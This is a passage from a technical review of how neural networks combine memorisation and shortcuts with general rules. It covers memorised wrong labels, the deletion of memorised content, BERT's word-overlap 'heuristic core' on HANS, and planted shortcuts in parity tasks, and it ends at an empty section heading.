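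Some of the damage may come from deleting more of the stream than the control edits did, which weakens the comparison. A probe that distinguishes 20 people can use up to 20 directions in each round, whereas the two controls each removed a single direction, either random or based on the average bridge entity. The edit also harmed ordinary answers more than memorised ones, so the memories cannot depend on the bridge entity alone.

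That partial dependence makes sense because the network would get other questions wrong if it changed its answer whenever it found Drew and "crush". On average, 20 of the two-step questions lead through Drew's crush, and nearly all have the correct label, Helen. To store an exception for Adam's mentor, the network also needs information that identifies that question. Disabling the main attention heads in the two-step procedure greatly weakened correct answers to new questions but had a milder effect on memorised ones, which supports this account.

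Du and colleagues also compared the *circuits*, or sets of connections between components, that the network needs for new questions and for memorised labels. They estimated each connection's importance from how much its activation changed between two inputs and how sensitive the output was to that change. They kept enough connections to recover 90% to 99% of the difference in scores between the two inputs. The two circuits overlapped heavily, and the circuit for the general rule was often a subset of the one for memorisation.

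If memorisation adds connections to the general mechanism, we would expect the general circuit to be a subset of the memorisation circuit. But the memorisation circuit for addition contained a very large share of all connections, so it would include most of any smaller circuit by chance. Du and colleagues report no comparison with chance overlap. The bridge-entity experiment is better evidence of reuse, because it disrupts a particular intermediate result.

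Du and colleagues found out how some exceptions work in the addition network. One neuron in a later layer responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. For 3,536 + 4,028, whose sum is 7,564, its activation was 2.07 before memorisation. After the network memorised the wrong answer 6,108, the activation for this example fell to 0.18, while the neuron's overall pattern hardly changed. They call such local changes "outlier heuristics".

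They then replaced the activations in whole feed-forward layers with those from a copy of the network saved at step 1,000, before it had memorised the wrong labels. In the later layers, this greatly weakened the memorised answers but had little effect on the rule. The general mechanism therefore does not need the adjustments that store the memorised answers, even though those answers depend on parts of it.

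These networks learn the general rule first, and memorisation of individual examples then builds on it. The usual account of layering has the reverse order, with a general procedure growing out of an early shortcut. Once the rule works, most of the remaining error comes from the 5% of examples with wrong labels. Small changes to existing neurons can correct that error without a separate path from input to answer. Memorisation reuses the rule's intermediate results as input, and its answer then outweighs the rule's.

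The order of learning may matter for this structure. Liu and Lu's networks fitted wrong labels slightly earlier than correct ones, when there was no general rule to build on. But those networks also lacked the layers needed for reuse, so the comparison can't separate the effect of order from the effect of architecture. Du and colleagues cite grokking as evidence that networks do not always learn the general rule first.

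### Facts learned by rote and then generalised

Wu, Das and colleagues (not the Wu who led the variable-tracing study) deliberately reversed the order in *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025). They first trained pretrained language models to memorise invented facts in a fixed form, with a meaningless token between the two names. A model might learn "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross" without any sign that [X] stands for "mother". After 20 passes through 100 facts for each of five relations, they trained the models for one more pass on half the facts, now phrased as meaningful prompts.

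In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the average probability of the correct name rose from 0.18 to 0.79 when the new prompt asked about the other half of the facts. The second stage of training had not included those facts, so the model must have retrieved them from what it had learned by rote. The probability rose less for prompts with new wording, from 0 to 0.17.

Wu, Das and colleagues gave models different amounts of rote training on facts about authors, followed by the same second stage. More memorisation helped the models answer questions with new wording, raising accuracy from 35% after three passes to 98% after ten. Going from ten passes to 20 did not improve accuracy, but it raised the probability of the right name from 0.62 to 0.69. The effect did not appear when the models memorised pairs of names without the token, so they seem to need something that stands for the relation.

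Memorisation can therefore come first and supply material for more general use, but that doesn't make it an early version of a general algorithm. An invented person's mother can't be worked out from a rule, so the models have to keep the facts in memory, and the second stage teaches them a new way to retrieve those facts. The models had also learned during pretraining what "mother" means. The experiment shows that rote learning need not block later generalisation, but not how a network moves from memorised sums to addition.

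### Deleting memorised content

If separate neurons store the exceptions, a researcher can delete those neurons and leave the rule intact. Pruning did this in the modular-addition network with squaring neurons. But IPR can identify which neurons to delete only because researchers already know that the general solution uses waves, and it worked poorly when the same neurons stored both the rule and the exceptions.

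When memorisation and the rule share circuits, the effect of a deletion depends on which part of the circuit is removed. In the two-step task, removing the bridge entity or the main early heads damaged the rule more than the memorised answers. In the addition task, disabling two of the early heads affected the rule only mildly but removed only part of the memorisation. The late adjustments are a better target because the exceptions depend on the rule but not the other way round. However, deleting the adjusted neurons would still remove their contribution to the rule, and restoring their old activations requires a copy of the network from before it memorised the labels.

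Another approach is to edit directions in the weights instead of whole neurons. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) estimated the curvature of the loss in each direction, averaged over many examples. This average is high for directions that many examples use and close to zero for those that matter for only a few. They deleted the low-curvature directions from selected layers.

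In an image classifier trained with 10% wrong labels, this cut the share of wrong labels that the network reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%. The network gave the true label for 66.5% of those images, up from 10.5%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Most of the correct answers had already been recoverable, as in the networks with hidden addition rules.

In a language model with 7 billion parameters, the same method cut exact recitation of memorised training passages from 99.9% to 3.4% and left logical reasoning at 95–106% of its original level. But arithmetic fell to 66–74% and recall of facts without a source text to 74–86%. Merullo and colleagues suggest that these abilities also rely on directions that few examples use, which the method removes.

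Memorised text may be harder to remove than wrong labels because it resembles the rest of the training data. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained language models on short stories and repeated 100 of them 128 times. For other models, they attached random sequences of tokens to the repeated stories. Removing the neurons linked to the memorised content damaged general language ability less when that content was random than when it was ordinary prose.

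Ghosal and colleagues then tried to separate memorisation from general ability by updating certain neurons only on repeated stories and the rest only on other text. The models learned less well, and removing the memorising neurons still harmed performance on new text because the other neurons had adapted to their presence during training.

Ghosal and colleagues' alternative gives each repeated text its own small set of neurons, which are active only for that text, while shared neurons learn from all texts. In models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, switching off the text-specific neurons closed more than half of the gap in loss between repeated and new text. The models performed as well on new text as models trained in the ordinary way. The method requires labels that identify repeated texts during training, although they found that it tolerated errors in up to 10% of the labels.

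## Sentence inference in BERT: general behaviour built on word-overlap heads

The language model BERT seems to have learned extra attention heads that use the output of simpler ones to handle sentences where a simple word-overlap shortcut fails. Bhaskar and colleagues call the simpler heads the *heuristic core*. Their ablations are good evidence that the general behaviour depends on some of these heads. It is less clear whether the heads first developed for the shortcut, or whether the shortcut still affects the model's answers.

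### The word-overlap heuristic

BERT first learns to predict missing words in a large amount of ordinary text (*pretraining*), then trains further on a specific task (*fine-tuning*). Here the task is *natural language inference*, in which the model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (*entailment*), contradicts it or does neither. Bhaskar and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, a dataset with about 393,000 training pairs.

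One shortcut is to answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a test set called HANS to detect this *word-overlap heuristic*. The heuristic correctly predicts that "The lawyer was advised by the actor" implies "The actor advised the lawyer". But it also predicts that "The doctors visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctors", which is wrong because the subject and object are swapped.

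HANS contains 30,000 pairs, and the word-overlap rule predicts "entailment" for all of them. This is correct for half of the pairs, and the other half are conflict inputs. Some of these test a narrower form of the rule, which applies when the hypothesis is a complete clause of the premise. For instance, "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" does not imply "The actor slept".

The BERT model that McCoy and colleagues tested behaved almost as if it always followed the word-overlap rule, recognising nearly all the entailments but getting none of the swapped pairs right. Some people also find the sentences hard, but crowd workers did about equally well on entailments (75%) and conflict pairs (77%), so difficulty alone does not explain the model's one-sided errors.

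MNLI gives a model little evidence against the rule. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training pairs that support it and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could handle them with a second shortcut. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) counted 727 contradicting pairs, still under 0.2% of the training set. Yet as they removed more of these pairs from training, accuracy on HANS fell, to near chance in most pretrained models. Removing the same number of random pairs had no such effect.

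The shortage of conflict pairs may also explain why generalisation comes late. In Bhaskar and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on ordinary sentences levelled off early in fine-tuning, and accuracy on HANS began to rise much later.

BERT generalises much better in some training runs than in others. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned it 100 times on MNLI in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. Accuracy on ordinary sentences ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%, but accuracy on swapped pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The BERT model in the heuristic-core study got 86.7% of swapped pairs right, more than any of those 100, so it generalised unusually well.

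Even this model did not generalise to every kind of conflict pair. It got only 33.0% of the pairs with an "if" clause right, which is worse than guessing. On those pairs, it still mostly behaved as the shortcut predicts.

### Pruning one model in twelve ways

Bhaskar and colleagues made twelve subnetworks of BERT, each with half of the model's heads and feed-forward blocks removed. All twelve nearly matched the full model on ordinary sentences, but they did well on different parts of HANS. One got 41.4% of the swapped pairs and 18.0% of the "if" pairs right, while another got 19.5% and 50.2%.

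The second subnetwork did better than the full model on "if" pairs, so pruning probably removed something that had pushed the full model towards "entailment". But overall accuracy on conflict pairs fell steadily as pruning increased.

At 70% sparsity, the subnetworks behaved as the heuristic predicts. They got almost no conflict pairs right, but did slightly better than the full model on pairs where the heuristic is correct. They still reached 74–76% on ordinary sentences, compared with 83.3% for the full model.

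The strict overlap rule can't account for most of that accuracy, because fewer than 1% of the MNLI training pairs have complete overlap. Partial overlap and other cues, such as negation words, probably contribute. So although the subnetworks are "pure heuristics" in that they fail on HANS, they contain more than one simple rule.

The searches could have removed feed-forward blocks, but none did. The results therefore show which heads the subnetworks share, but not how the shortcut and the general mechanism use the feed-forward blocks.

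### Two predictions of the competing-subnetworks account

If BERT learned to generalise through the kind of competition Merrill and colleagues described in sparse parity, the subnetworks that generalise should share few components with those that don't. The model's *effective size* should also shrink as it starts to generalise. Effective size is the size of the smallest subnetwork that performs about as well as the full model, and in the sparse-parity network it fell to six or eight neurons out of 1,000.

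The first prediction failed because nine attention heads appeared in all twelve subnetworks at 50% sparsity and all twelve at 70%. If the heads had been chosen at random, the twelve sparser subnetworks would almost never have shared a single head. Heads that appeared often at one sparsity also tended to appear often at the other (a rank correlation of 0.82). The nine heads were already in subnetworks from the last checkpoint before the model began to generalise.

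This overlap is strong evidence against two separate sets of heads, but doesn't show what the shared heads compute. Every search was designed to preserve the same model's predictions, so any generally useful head is likely to appear in all the results. Other fine-tuning runs might also produce a different core. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, had earlier found that the best subnetworks of fine-tuned BERT were unstable and that meaningful attention patterns did not explain their success.

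The second prediction also failed. Bhaskar and colleagues pruned checkpoints to a range of sizes and found that the effective size for HANS rose steeply as the model generalised. The effective size for ordinary sentences stayed roughly constant, so the extra components must mainly have served the conflict pairs.

The rise alone doesn't show reuse, since a separate general mechanism could need more heads than the shortcut. The case for reuse depends mainly on the shared heads and on what the model can still do without them.

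### Removing the shared heads

Four of the nine heads attend mostly from a word in one sentence to the same word in the other. The remaining heads in the lower layers attend to the previous or next token, and those in the higher layers often attend to the token that separates the sentences. Bhaskar and colleagues regard the heads as a source of shallow features because these patterns are all simple.

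They then ablated the heads in the full model. The table shows the most informative results, with heads labelled by layer and position. All columns except the first cover conflict pairs from HANS.

| Heads removed | Ordinary MNLI pairs | Subject and object swapped | Misleading prepositional phrase | Clause after "if" | Clause after a verb such as "believed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% | 73.5% | 33.0% | 33.4% |
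| One head outside the core (average) | 83.2% | 86.2% | 73.1% | 33.5% | 34.1% |
| 2.5 | 83.4% | 70.3% | 58.6% | 28.5% | 23.6% |
| 3.7 | 83.5% | 68.6% | 60.2% | 28.2% | 23.0% |
| 4.0 | 82.9% | 45.4% | 41.8% | 21.2% | 12.7% |
| 8.11 | 81.0% | 88.3% | 76.5% | 37.6% | 34.1% |
| 10.10 | 81.5% | 84.7% | 72.2% | 41.1% | 38.7% |
| 2.5, 3.7 and 4.0 together | 80.4% | 3.6% | 11.1% | 20.1% | 4.7% |

Removing head 4.0 alone cuts accuracy on swapped pairs from 86.7% to 45.4%. Also removing heads 2.5 and 3.7 cuts it to 3.6%, while accuracy on ordinary sentences falls by less than three percentage points. These heads also appear in subnetworks that get almost no swapped pairs right, so they can't produce the general behaviour on their own. Other components probably depend on these heads' output to tell who did what to whom.

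Bhaskar and colleagues also point out that removing the three heads together does more damage than the separate removals would suggest. This is true for swapped pairs, where the joint loss is 83.1 points and the separate losses add up to 75.8, but not for "if" pairs, where the joint loss is 12.9 points and the separate losses add up to 21.1. The larger joint loss on swapped pairs could also mean that the three heads partly compensate for one another, as attention layers did in "The Hydra Effect", so it is not separate evidence that later heads depend on them.

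A more direct test would trace head 4.0's output to the later heads that use it. Comparing the head's direct and total effects would also help. Bhaskar and colleagues report neither analysis, so their evidence for reuse is the combination of shared heads and selective damage.

### Shared features and the surviving rule

The general mechanism can reuse word-overlap features even if the model no longer follows the rule that overlap means entailment. To determine that "The doctors visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctors", a model has to match each noun with its counterpart and compare their roles. The matching is also useful for the shortcut, which predicts entailment without comparing roles.

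The ablations suggest that heads 2.5, 3.7 and 4.0 contribute more to the comparison than to the shortcut. If the shortcut depended mainly on these heads, removing them should have weakened it, but the model wrongly answered "entailment" for 96.4% of the swapped pairs. The remaining heads may supply enough information for that answer, or the model may give it by default when it can't compare the roles. Accuracy on HANS pairs that really are entailments would help distinguish these explanations, but the ablation results don't include it.

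Heads 8.11 and 10.10 fit the idea of a surviving shortcut better. Removing either one lowers accuracy on ordinary sentences by about two points but raises it on "if" pairs, by 4.6 and 8.1 points. This is expected if the model overrides a shortcut, since removing the shortcut should help on conflict inputs and hurt where it is useful. But the gains are modest, come from a single model, and are not consistent across kinds of conflict pair. The nine heads may therefore include some that mainly supply features and others that still push the model towards the shortcut's answer.

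Comparisons between BERT models also suggest that the features and the decision rule are in different parts of the model. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) selected, from the 100 models in the earlier study, the ten that did best and the ten that did worst on the word-overlap part of HANS. They then combined the early layers of one model with the later layers of another and measured accuracy on ordinary sentences.

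When the switch from the first model's layers to the second's came early, accuracy barely changed, whichever models were combined. When more than three quarters of the layers came from the first model, accuracy fell significantly if one model generalised well and the other poorly, but barely changed if both were of the same kind. So both groups seem to compute similar features in their early layers and use them differently near the end. Heads 2.5, 3.7 and 4.0 are all in early layers, so models that rely on the shortcut may have them too.

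To test whether the model that generalises still contains the shortcut, researchers could run an interchange intervention on swapped pairs. They would replace the output of a late core head, such as 8.11, with its output for a pair with little overlap. If the score for "entailment" fell even on swapped pairs that the model already classified correctly, the head would still be raising that score, as the shortcut predicts, with other components overriding it.

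### Heads that may predate fine-tuning

Bhaskar and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on QQP, a dataset where the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Word overlap is misleading here too, as in "Is a contagious yawn also fake?" and "Is a fake yawn also contagious?" Eight heads appeared in all of this model's subnetworks, five of which were also in the MNLI core. Removing head 4.0 again did the most damage, cutting accuracy on misleading pairs from 14.8% to 3.3%.

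The two models were trained on different tasks but started from the same pretrained BERT. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore suggest that some of the heads already detected word overlap before fine-tuning, but they leave this question for later work. Finding the nine heads in an early fine-tuning checkpoint can't answer it, because even the earliest such checkpoint comes after pretraining.

Other studies make the suggestion plausible. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) reports that some heads in pretrained BERT attend to fixed positions, such as a neighbouring token, or to the separator. Some of the heads in the heuristic core have the same patterns. *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and Bordia, 2019) reports no substantial difference between the grammatical relations that can be read from BERT's attention before and after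 fine-tuning on MNLI. But neither result shows that head 4.0 already matched repeated words in the pretrained model.

If it did, pretraining would have supplied features that both procedures use, and the shortcut would merely have been the first to use them on this task. The general mechanism would not have developed from the shortcut, even though they share heads, and BERT might have learned it just as well without ever following the overlap rule. A simple first check would be to inspect these heads in the pretrained model. A stronger test would be to fine-tune BERT on data in which overlap doesn't predict entailment, then see whether the general mechanism uses the same heads.

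### Deleting the shortcut without losing the general behaviour

The ablation results show that deleting heads 2.5, 3.7 and 4.0 because they respond to repeated words would make the model less robust. It would still do fairly well on an ordinary test but would get almost every swapped pair wrong.

More selective deletion can work better. In *Debiasing Masks*, Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) removed individual weights instead of whole heads. They chose which weights to remove using a loss that gives less importance to training examples that are easy for a weak model. Accuracy on HANS as a whole rose from 62.0% to 68.7%, while accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 84.4% to 81.9%. Without this loss, pruning raised accuracy on HANS only to 64.2%.

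Meissner and colleagues' method removed more weights from early layers than from later ones. They suggest that early layers may encode the bias, or that changing them may do less harm to ordinary performance. This result can be consistent with the importance of early heads in the heuristic core, because each head has many weights and only some of them may support the shortcut.

In *A Win-win Deal*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2022) used HANS-like examples to choose which weights of fine-tuned BERT to keep. The resulting subnetworks reached nearly 100% on HANS with 20–70% of the weights removed. Bhaskar and colleagues found that sparser subnetworks generalise worse, but they were looking for components that reproduce what the full model does, whereas Liu and colleagues were looking for weights that give the right answers.

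A search over millions of weights for a subnetwork can also learn the task by itself. Liu and colleagues found subnetworks with very high accuracy on HANS even in BERT that had been pretrained but not fine-tuned. Their results show that BERT's weights can support a nearly unbiased solution, but not that the fine-tuned model contained one as a separate mechanism.

Erasing features from the model's activations can also be harmful. *UNMASK* (2026) compares several ways of reducing shortcuts, including LEACE, which removes information a linear classifier could use to detect a chosen feature. LEACE improved BERT's scores on conflict pairs, but accuracy on real entailments fell to 72%, while every other method kept it above 97%. This would make sense if correct entailment judgements use some of the same information as the shortcut.

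### RoBERTa, GPT-2 and later work

Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the main experiments with RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. It generalised better than BERT, scoring 99.4% on swapped pairs and 83.1% on "if" pairs. Subnetworks at 50% sparsity again scored similarly on ordinary sentences (84.1–85.8%) but varied much more on swapped pairs (46.0–87.0%). Eleven heads appeared in every subnetwork and were already present before generalisation. Effective size rose when accuracy on HANS did.

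Removing single core heads had smaller effects in RoBERTa than in BERT. Removing the most important one, 6.11, cut accuracy from 99.4% to 89.8% on swapped pairs and from 93.2% to 73.9% on pairs with a misleading prepositional phrase. Removing a head outside the core changed accuracy by less than one point on average. The RoBERTa results therefore support the main finding, although no test removed several core heads together.

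The results for GPT-2 small are more mixed. The model generalised so poorly that Bhaskar and colleagues used only the "if" conflict pairs, on which it scored 47.4%. Effective size rose with generalisation, as in the other models, and twelve heads appeared in every subnetwork. But as the subnetworks became sparser, their average accuracy on the "if" pairs rose, from 26.9% at 40% sparsity to 33.9% at 60%, while they got worse at recognising real entailments.

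Removing core head 5.5 from GPT-2 raised accuracy on "if" pairs to 57.6%, while removing core head 4.9 instead lowered it to 34.5%. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 learned shortcuts for contradiction as well as entailment. If so, a sparse subnetwork could get more conflict pairs right just by answering "contradiction" more often. These results are therefore weak evidence that a core of shallow features supports better generalisation.

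No study published by October 2026 appears to have repeated the heuristic-core experiment directly, but two recent papers found shared heads in other language models. One of them, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), found that the Pythia models' circuits for different inputs share a core rich in heads that copy earlier tokens. This makes a stable core more plausible in general, but the task it studied has no early shortcut that a later mechanism corrects.

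*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) supports a more cautious interpretation. It examines three heads in Llama-3.2-3B that appear in the circuits for several tasks. One attends mainly to the start of the text, and the other two attend to whichever tokens matter for the task. The paper treats this as preliminary evidence that shared heads are general-purpose. The same could be true of some heads in BERT's core, especially those that attend to neighbouring tokens or the separator.

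The three models in the heuristic-core study are small by current standards, with roughly 110 to 125 million parameters each. Bhaskar and colleagues advise caution in applying the results to models with 7 billion or more parameters, which may generalise differently.

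## Planted shortcuts in parity tasks: data mix, model size and training order

BERT's pretraining makes it hard to tell what its shortcut developed from. In an artificial task, researchers can plant a shortcut, choose how often it works and train many networks that differ in only one respect. Chou and Hoang did this and found that a network can be more likely to learn the true rule when the shortcut works more often. The effect depends on the task and the architecture, and their explanation is doubtful.

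### The parity of a sum

The network takes five integers between 0 and 19 as input and must output whether their sum is odd or even. The shortcut is to output whether the largest integer is odd or even. For 4, 7, 12, 3 and 9, the shortcut gives the wrong answer, because the sum, 35, is odd and the largest integer, 12, is even.

Chou and Hoang trained small transformers on 16,384 examples and varied r, the share of examples where the shortcut gives the right answer. They then tested the models on an adversarial set of 2,048 conflict inputs, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Accuracy near zero on this set suggests that a model is using the shortcut, while accuracy of about 50% suggests that it is guessing.

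They trained 30 networks per setting, each from a different random seed, for 15,000 passes through the data. A network counted as generalising if it got the whole adversarial set right at any regular check, even if it got worse afterwards. The table shows the share of networks that generalised.

| Network | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
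| Two layers, one head per layer | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads per layer | 0% | 43% | 77% |

When r is 0.5, the largest integer provides no information about the answer. A more reliable shortcut helped the two-layer networks, but most one-layer networks kept relying on it. With r at 0.7 or above, the one-layer networks got nearly all the agreement inputs right but averaged 1–20% accuracy on the adversarial set.

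The two-layer results were similar when the shortcut used the first integer instead of the largest. With two heads per layer, the share of networks that generalised rose from 0% to 67% and then 77%. But when the integers ranged only from 0 to 10, all ten two-layer, two-head networks generalised at each value of r, even with balanced data.

### Vanishing gradients on solved examples

Chou and Hoang's explanation is *shortcut saturation*. Once a network answers an example correctly and confidently, the loss on that example is close to zero, so its gradient is too small to change the weights much. When r is 0.9, the shortcut soon solves most of the training examples. The examples it misclassifies keep producing large gradients, which could then reorganise the network if it has enough capacity.

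They estimate that the gradient from each minority example is at least r/(1 − r) times that from a majority example, which is 9 times when r is 0.9. A network that has learned only the shortcut gives the same ratio. Its loss is lowest when it assigns the shortcut's answer a probability of 0.9. Each example's gradient with respect to the scores is proportional to the probability assigned to the wrong answer, which is then 0.1 for an agreement input and 0.9 for a conflict input.

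But the training data contains nine times as many agreement inputs. In ten typical examples, nine push towards the shortcut with a strength of 0.1 each and one pushes against it with a strength of 0.9, so the two sides cancel. A ratio of 9 therefore indicates that a network has settled on the shortcut, not that it is about to abandon it. The one-layer, one-head networks fit this description. Their measured ratio was 8.8, and the gradients from the two groups pointed in almost exactly opposite directions.

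In the two-layer, two-head networks, the ratio averaged 16.8, enough for the minority to outweigh the majority, but it varied widely between runs. It was also measured at the end of training, after most of these networks had generalised, so it could be a result of generalisation rather than its cause. Chou and Hoang say that their analyses establish correlations and leave direct causal interventions to future work.

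The two groups of examples oppose each other only over the shortcut. Both push towards the true rule, because it gives the right answer to all of them. A network that has learned nothing gives each answer a probability of 50%, so the average push towards the true rule is 0.5. Once it has learned the shortcut, the average is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

This is 36% of the original push. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) derives the general factor, 4r(1 − r). Learning the shortcut raises the minority's share of the push towards the true rule from a tenth to a half, but weakens the total push.

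Earlier research emphasised this weakening. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for the slower learning of rare features when common ones already help to classify the same examples. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) illustrates it with a network that learns to separate two groups of points along one axis and ignores the other axis. The first axis is enough to classify every point, so no misclassified points remain to make the network learn the second. Chou and Hoang's training data always includes a minority of examples that the shortcut misclassifies. Those examples can explain why a network eventually leaves the shortcut, but not why training with a reliable shortcut should help it more than training without one.

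### Attention heads that changed function

Chou and Hoang tested each head separately and counted it as serving the true rule if zeroing it reduced accuracy on both agreement and conflict inputs, and swapping it between the two input types transferred performance in both directions. When the two-layer networks first generalised, 96–100% of their heads met both conditions.

This is evidence against a lasting split in which one head keeps the shortcut while another learns the true rule. The heads may still split this way early in training. With r at 0.9, the first head that served the true rule appeared after about 960 epochs on average in networks with two heads per layer, and after about 3,230 in networks with one. Chou and Hoang suggest that one head takes on the shortcut early, leaving the other free to learn the rule.

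The standard for a head is lenient, because its effect on each kind of input only has to be positive. A head could help overall and still slightly favour the answer suggested by the largest integer. To test for this, a researcher could add 1 to the largest integer and subtract 1 from another. Changing 4, 7, 12, 3 and 9 to 4, 6, 13, 3 and 9 leaves the sum at 35, but the shortcut's answer changes from even to odd. If the score for "odd" rose consistently across many such pairs, the shortcut would still be affecting the output.

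Chou and Hoang also examined two parts of each head. The *query-key circuit* determines which tokens the head attends to, and the *output-value circuit* determines what it writes when it does. A head that implements the shortcut gives larger integers higher attention scores. At r = 0.9, the rank correlation between score and size peaked at about 0.98 in the two-layer, two-head networks and later fell to 0.68. In the one-layer, one-head networks, it stayed near 0.97.

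Attention changed in the same way. The largest integer ended with 22% of the attention in the two-layer, two-head networks that generalised and 62% in those that did not. An even spread over the five integers would give it 20%. Chou and Hoang measured this on only one example sequence for each kind of input.

Switching off attention in the version with the first-integer shortcut raised adversarial accuracy by 42 percentage points in the one-layer, one-head networks trained at r = 0.9, and lowered it by 28 points in the two-layer, two-head networks that had generalised. The one-layer networks had scored close to zero, so the ablation brought them near the 50% expected from guessing. It removed the shortcut but did not reveal a hidden general mechanism.

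### A code for odd and even that both rules can use

The output-value circuits changed much less than the attention patterns. Chou and Hoang measured how well these circuits distinguished odd integers from even ones, on a scale with a maximum of 0.867. In the two-layer, two-head networks at r = 0.9, the score was already 0.80 when the shortcut was strongest, and 0.86 when the networks generalised. In networks with the same architecture trained on balanced data, it stayed around 0.29.

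The shortcut may therefore have taught the network to tell odd from even, which the true rule needs for all five integers. In that case, the network replaced the shortcut's attention pattern but reused its encoding of odd and even. The one-layer networks that kept using the shortcut also had a fairly good encoding, so learning the true rule must also require the network to spread its attention across the integers and combine the results.

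Reuse would explain a result that does not fit saturation well. In another version of the task, the answer was the remainder of the sum after division by 3, and the shortcut was the remainder of the first integer. An uninformative shortcut is right a third of the time in this version. Two-layer, two-head networks generalised in 93% of runs when the shortcut was right 15% of the time (r = 0.15), 0% when it was right 33% of the time and 90% when it was right half the time.

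Chou and Hoang suggest that examples where the shortcut is wrong can also saturate. But with r at 0.15, the first integer only makes one answer less likely and leaves the other two equally likely. From that integer alone, the network can give the right answer a probability of at most 42.5%, so the majority examples would keep producing large gradients. Those gradients would still train the network to encode remainders, and a transformer uses the same initial embedding for an integer wherever it appears in the sequence.

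The results are weaker when the shortcut is the remainder of the largest integer. Two-layer, two-head networks generalised in 27%, 3% and 17% of runs at the same three values of r. One-layer, one-head networks did so in 27%, 7% and 50%, and that 50% is higher than the rate for any two-layer network on this task. Uninformative shortcuts again gave the worst results, but a second layer no longer helped. Chou and Hoang have no explanation for this reversal.

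### Networks that returned to the shortcut

Some networks that learned the true rule later lost it. In the first task, with r at 0.9, Chou and Hoang raised the weight-decay coefficient from 0.1 to 0.4 for the two-layer, two-head networks. Of the 30 networks, 21 reached perfect adversarial accuracy, but 15 of these fell back to almost the same performance as the shortcut. Some networks also fell back with the coefficient at 0.1.

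In the modular-addition networks, weight decay favoured the general mechanism over memorisation, but a general mechanism does not always need smaller weights than the alternative. Here the shortcut may need much smaller weights than adding up all five integers, so strong weight decay could favour it even though it gets 10% of the training examples wrong. Chou and Hoang did not measure how large the weights need to be for each solution. The networks could also have abandoned the true rule because training became unstable.

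It is unclear whether these networks recovered an old shortcut or learned it again. Just before the collapse, the heads that implemented the true rule may still have had a weak preference for the largest integer. If so, testing pairs such as 12 and 7 against 13 and 6 at that checkpoint should reveal it. If the preference was absent, the network must have relearned the shortcut, which would be easy because it still encoded whether numbers were odd or even.

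### When the shortcut and the rule use different inputs

Qiu and colleagues found that networks took longer to learn the true rule when the shortcut was more reliable. The networks received strings of bits and had to give the parity of ten of them, and the shortcut was the parity of four other bits. Each network had one hidden layer of 100 neurons and received new examples at every training step. The delay grew sharply once the shortcut's reliability, r, passed a certain value, but even at r = 0.99 the networks eventually learned the true rule perfectly.

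These results may differ from Chou and Hoang's because only their shortcut supplies something useful. The largest integer is part of the sum, whereas knowing the parity of four bits does not help with ten different ones. The architectures and measurements also differ, so the comparison is not decisive. A cleaner test would add an unrelated symbol to each of Chou and Hoang's sequences and make it agree with the answer in 90% of examples. This shortcut should help if saturation is beneficial by itself, but not if the benefit comes from a reusable representation of odd and even.

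Qiu and colleagues' networks also kept the shortcut when r was high. One group of neurons had large weights on the four shortcut bits, and another gradually developed large weights on the ten relevant bits. The shortcut neurons and their connections to the output remained strong long after the network had learned the true rule, but they faded when r was about 0.6.

A formula from the paper shows why keeping the shortcut can be useful. Suppose the true rule adds T to the score of the right answer, and the shortcut adds S to the score of its own answer. With σ as the function that turns a score into a probability, the average loss is proportional to

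L = −r log σ(T + S) − (1 − r) log σ(T − S)

On agreement inputs the two scores add, and on conflict inputs the shortcut reduces the right answer's lead. When r is 0.9 and the network has not learned the true rule (T = 0), this loss is lowest at an S of about 2.2. As T grows, the best S falls only to about 1.1. At r = 0.6, it falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The best network therefore overrides the shortcut without removing it, because the shortcut still increases confidence on most examples.

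As T grows, keeping S helps very little, so a strong enough weight penalty should remove the shortcut. But Qiu and colleagues report that at high r it persisted even with regularisation. When they retrained only the last layer, on data in which the shortcut was right half the time, the shortcut neurons had less influence and accuracy on conflict inputs improved. This is good evidence that those neurons had still been contributing to wrong answers.

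In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study an even simpler case, in which the true rule depends on two bits and the shortcut on one other bit. They prove that if conflict inputs are rare enough, the network gets almost all of them wrong, even when it has enough training examples to learn the true rule if there were no shortcut. The proof requires the share of conflict inputs to shrink towards zero as the strings get longer.

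LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations had a different outcome when the share of conflict inputs was larger and fixed. The shortcut grew rapidly and then weakened. Several neurons began to learn the true rule, while others kept the shortcut. The two researchers call this preliminary evidence, and their networks had only ten neurons, but the result agrees with the separate groups of neurons in the larger networks.

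### Teaching the rule before the exceptions

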